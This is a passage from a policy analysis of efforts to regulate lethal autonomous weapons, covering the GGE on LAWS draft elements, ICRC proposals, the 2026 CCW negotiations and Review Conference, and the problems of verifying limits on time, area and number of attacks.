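ARI gives the example of Maven, the American targeting software, whose image recognition was trained mostly on pictures of the Middle East and Afghanistan. It did not work well enough when the military tried to track refugees in Ukraine after Russia's invasion, and developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine to its training data. A model card could have warned users beforehand. For a weapon, such a warning could keep K low, because a commander would know not to send the drone to places unlike those in its training data. But a card can list only the gaps that somebody has found, so if developers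 had not noticed that the drone relied on dirt tracks, its card would not mention this.

### The draft of December 2025

The most detailed international attempt to limit autonomous weapons comes from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, the group negotiated a set of "elements" for a possible agreement.

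The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require. It also recommends ways for states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Most of these measures correspond to a value in the formula for damage potential.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Value limited | How it reduces the damage |
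|---|---|---|
| Restrict the types of targets | K and h | Fewer objects can trigger a wrong attack, and planners can leave out the most dangerous types |
| Restrict the area | K | The weapon comes across fewer objects |
| Restrict the duration | t | A failure ends even if nobody notices it |
| Restrict the number of attacks made autonomously | M | The weapon stops after a fixed number |
| Provide timely deactivation, self-destruction or similar | t | A person or a mechanism ends the failure |
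| Prevent significant changes to the mission without a person's involvement | K and r | The weapon cannot widen its own search or speed up its attacks |

Limiting the number of attacks is the most dependable of these measures, because it works even if the supervisor, the link and the clock all fail. If the eight-missile drone is limited to two attacks by itself, it can make at most two wrong ones. A software counter could fail along with the targeting, so the safest way to comply is to load only two missiles.

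The draft does not specify any figures. It also does not directly limit r, the rate of attack, although a supervisor who can stop a slow-attacking drone in time may be too slow to stop a fast-attacking one. A better rule would define "timely" deactivation relative to the weapon's rate of attack, for example by requiring that someone be able to stop it before its third attack.

The draft lets states choose between ensuring that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it. A loitering munition with no recall function could therefore comply if it destroyed itself at the end of its flight. That is reasonable for a munition with one warhead over open sea, but the draft would allow the same for a drone with eight missiles over a town, unless the restrictions on targets and area ruled the mission out.

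Under the draft, a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, and this explicitly includes changes through real-time machine learning. Outside missions, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, which can include updating its model at base.

The first provision protects the mission's parameters but not necessarily the model itself. A drone assigned to attack military trucks in one district would keep to those parameters even if the features its model used to identify military trucks gradually changed. The list of targets would stay the same, but K would rise. To close this gap, the rule would have to cover any in-flight change to the target-recognition software.

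The draft also leaves unclear how the limits would apply to many weapons at once. It describes an autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other technology. A swarm whose drones share their targets might therefore count as one system with one limit, while fifty drones that fly separately would probably count as 50 systems, each with its own limit, even if they have the same software and could all fail together. The draft mentions the scale of an operation, which a state could interpret as a limit on the total, but the draft doesn't require that interpretation.

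### What the ICRC wanted to add

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported the expert group's work but thought a binding agreement would need more. In its working paper for the group's last session, summarised by ICRC (2026), it urged states to keep all the elements in the draft and add two rules. One would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. The other would restrict autonomous attacks to "military objectives by nature", roughly meaning objects with a military purpose in themselves, such as tanks and missile launchers.

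The second rule is narrower than the December draft, which would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". Under the laws of war, an ordinary building or vehicle can become a military objective because of how an army uses it, and a drone cannot easily detect when that use has stopped.

The strike on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 shows the practical difference. If Ukrainian investigators are right, the Russian drone had learned to recognise propane tanks. The ICRC's rule would have prohibited the use of that software even if the petrol station was supplying military vehicles, because a propane tank is not military by nature. Without that rule, someone could argue that such a station was a lawful target and that its tanks were therefore military objects.

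Both additions mainly reduce K and h. They would keep weapons away from the targets that most resemble civilians and civilian property, but they would not limit how many attacks a failing drone could make on trucks it mistook for missile launchers. The ICRC's rules are therefore most useful together with the draft's limits on time and number.

### The expert group's last week

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On 3 September its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained his changes to the draft, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Several of the changes concerned the provisions that affect how much damage autonomous weapons can do.

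The chair removed a paragraph about making, acquiring and transferring weapons. In the December draft, it had called on states not to manufacture, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia had wanted the text to cover the risk of weapons passing to others after a sale.

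He also changed the paragraph on mission parameters to refer to "material" changes, because words such as "substantially" were too ambiguous. This seems a small improvement at best, since states can also disagree about which changes are material.

Another amendment changed the December draft's requirement that states ensure commanders and operators understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. The chair thought understanding was hard to ensure, so the new wording required only that these things "can be understood". A commander who has never studied a drone's weaknesses might still satisfy the new wording.

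Hours before the group adopted its report, the chair told delegates that the group's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. The group had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose, he said, according to the United Nations transcript. On this reading, a Patriot battery would seem to count as an autonomous weapon even while its crew approves every shot, because it can fire without approval. In Scharre's terms, it would be semi-autonomous when operated this way.

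The chair's approach has a safety advantage, because if only the mode in use mattered, a state could describe its drones as semi-autonomous until it changed a software setting. The approach also brings many existing air-defence systems under the definition, which may be one reason governments that own them do not want binding rules.

The definition excludes weapons sent against a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that this means a group the attackers have identified, such as a particular formation, not a category within which the weapon makes its own choice. A missile fired at a column of tanks that a pilot has found would fall outside the definition, while a Harpy looking for any radar would fall within it. This settles part of the old argument about whether homing missiles "select" their targets, but borderline cases would remain, such as a Brimstone missile searching an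 area marked on a map.

Turkey then stated for the record that it understood the paragraph on mission parameters to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within limits that a person had already authorised. That interpretation would permit a fail-dangerous drone, which uses force to defend itself after losing contact. Turkey also stated that the terms "control" and "human judgment" in the text do not create new legal standards or require constant direct human control, and that the report creates no new obligations.

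The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. A few days later, the chair presented it to diplomats preparing the CCW's Review Conference, where member states would decide what to do next. He called the result monumental, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. But Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

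The December wording on deactivation and learning is therefore good evidence of what states were discussing, but not of everything they finally agreed to. Even the agreed elements are only a non-binding starting point for a possible instrument.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Before the Review Conference, seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press, which cites Reuters.

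The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will meet again in 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. In 2028 it is due to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, as A News reports. Until then, the agreement creates no new restrictions, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) points out.

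Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted states to finish a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, stressed that the CCW had agreed to develop an international instrument after more than 10 years. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the remaining disagreements.

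The new mandate is somewhat stronger than the earlier one because it sets a date and calls for an instrument, not just elements of one. But the states that blocked negotiations in 2026 can also block a binding protocol in 2028, and the mandate gives them no reason to change their minds.

The figures that supporters often cite to show that most governments favour a treaty measure different degrees of commitment. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, 66 of them CCW members. It later counted more than 95 that expressed support for a treaty at the conference. Voting for a resolution commits a state to little, so the August count is probably the best indication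 of how many would have accepted specific limits at that time.

### The case for and against binding rules

Russia gave the clearest argument against new law at the September meeting. Its delegate said existing humanitarian law fully applies to weapons with artificial intelligence, and he saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions. He said states should choose their own forms of human control. He also claimed that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm in war, but offered no figures.

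Besides objecting to a treaty, the United States opposed the term "human control" in March 2026 and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead. This is consistent with the Pentagon's directive, which calls for human judgement but lets the amount depend on the circumstances. China was more open in September. It supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW, but only by consensus, so its position would not help supporters of a treaty overcome a veto.

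Existing law prohibits some of the worst uses. Nobody may launch a weapon whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires, however the weapon chooses its targets. But the law does not specify how many hours, square kilometres or attacks are too many. Two commanders could apply it in good faith to the same drone over the same town, and one could let the drone operate for 30 minutes while the other allowed eight hours. Austria wants a treaty largely because it fears that differing national interpretations will undermine the law.

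A treaty that set the same limits for every weapon would not work well. A limit of 30 minutes might be pointless for a mine that hunts submarines and far too long for an armed drone above a market. States could instead agree that whoever launches an autonomous weapon must first set and record limits on its targets, time, area and number of attacks, with stricter maximums where civilians are present. Investigators could then compare an attack with the limits the commander had set. Deveraux proposes similar requirements for the American military, so one can support the idea without wanting to ban autonomous weapons.

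Binding rules could also limit who gets the weapons. The UN human rights office warned before the conference that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. Armed groups do not sign treaties, so such a rule would have to work mainly by restricting what states and companies make and sell. The paragraph that the expert group dropped from the draft in September dealt with this, which makes it one of the more serious losses.

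Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. That is a reason to start negotiating soon, but it also means detailed technical rules could be out of date by the time they take effect. Limits on time, area and number should last longer than rules about particular kinds of software, because a drone with eight missiles can make eight wrong attacks whatever program selects its targets.

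Supporters who give up on consensus could move the negotiations to the General Assembly, as Stop Killer Robots has suggested. A treaty made there could be stricter because no single state could veto it. It would bind only the countries that joined, and Russia, which already uses drones of this kind, probably would not join. The treaty might still influence arms makers in member states and make some attacks more politically damaging to the attacker.

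### Whether anyone could check

Compliance with any treaty that limits autonomy is hard to verify. An inspector can count the missiles on a drone and see whether it has a radio, but cannot tell from the outside whether its software waits for approval, keeps to an area or stops learning once the drone takes off. Even if experts examined the code, the owner could install another version afterwards.

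States are also unlikely to allow such an examination. Turkey accepted the expert group's report on the understanding that nothing in it requires anyone to share source code or training data. A military has good reason to keep these secret, because an enemy who knew how a drone recognises its targets could learn to deceive it.

Investigators can uncover some violations after an attack if they can read the weapon's code, as Ukrainian officials say they did after the Zaporizhzhia strike. An attacker could prevent this simply by encrypting the weapon's computer. A treaty could require weapons to keep a protected record of who set their limits and when, but a single-use drone might destroy the record along with itself, and the state that launched it would have little reason to hand over a copy.

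Despite these problems, rules that cannot be verified can still be useful. No inspector can verify in advance that an army will not attack civilians, but the prohibition on such attacks gives soldiers a reason to refuse an order and courts a basis for punishing it. The December draft took a similar approach, calling on states to investigate and report possible violations through their own internal procedures. This works only to the extent that states are willing to find fault with their own forces.

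The more a military gives up by obeying a rule, the more verification the rule needs. Stop commands, timers and bans on untested learning also protect a military's own troops from its weapons, so it has a reason to comply even when nobody is checking, and states could probably agree on these rules without inspections. But a military that limits how many attacks a weapon can make after losing contact with its operators may lose a battle to one that cheats. The most promising limits of this kind are ones an inspector can see, such as two missiles on a drone that has room for eight, provided the inspector can return to check that nobody has added more.
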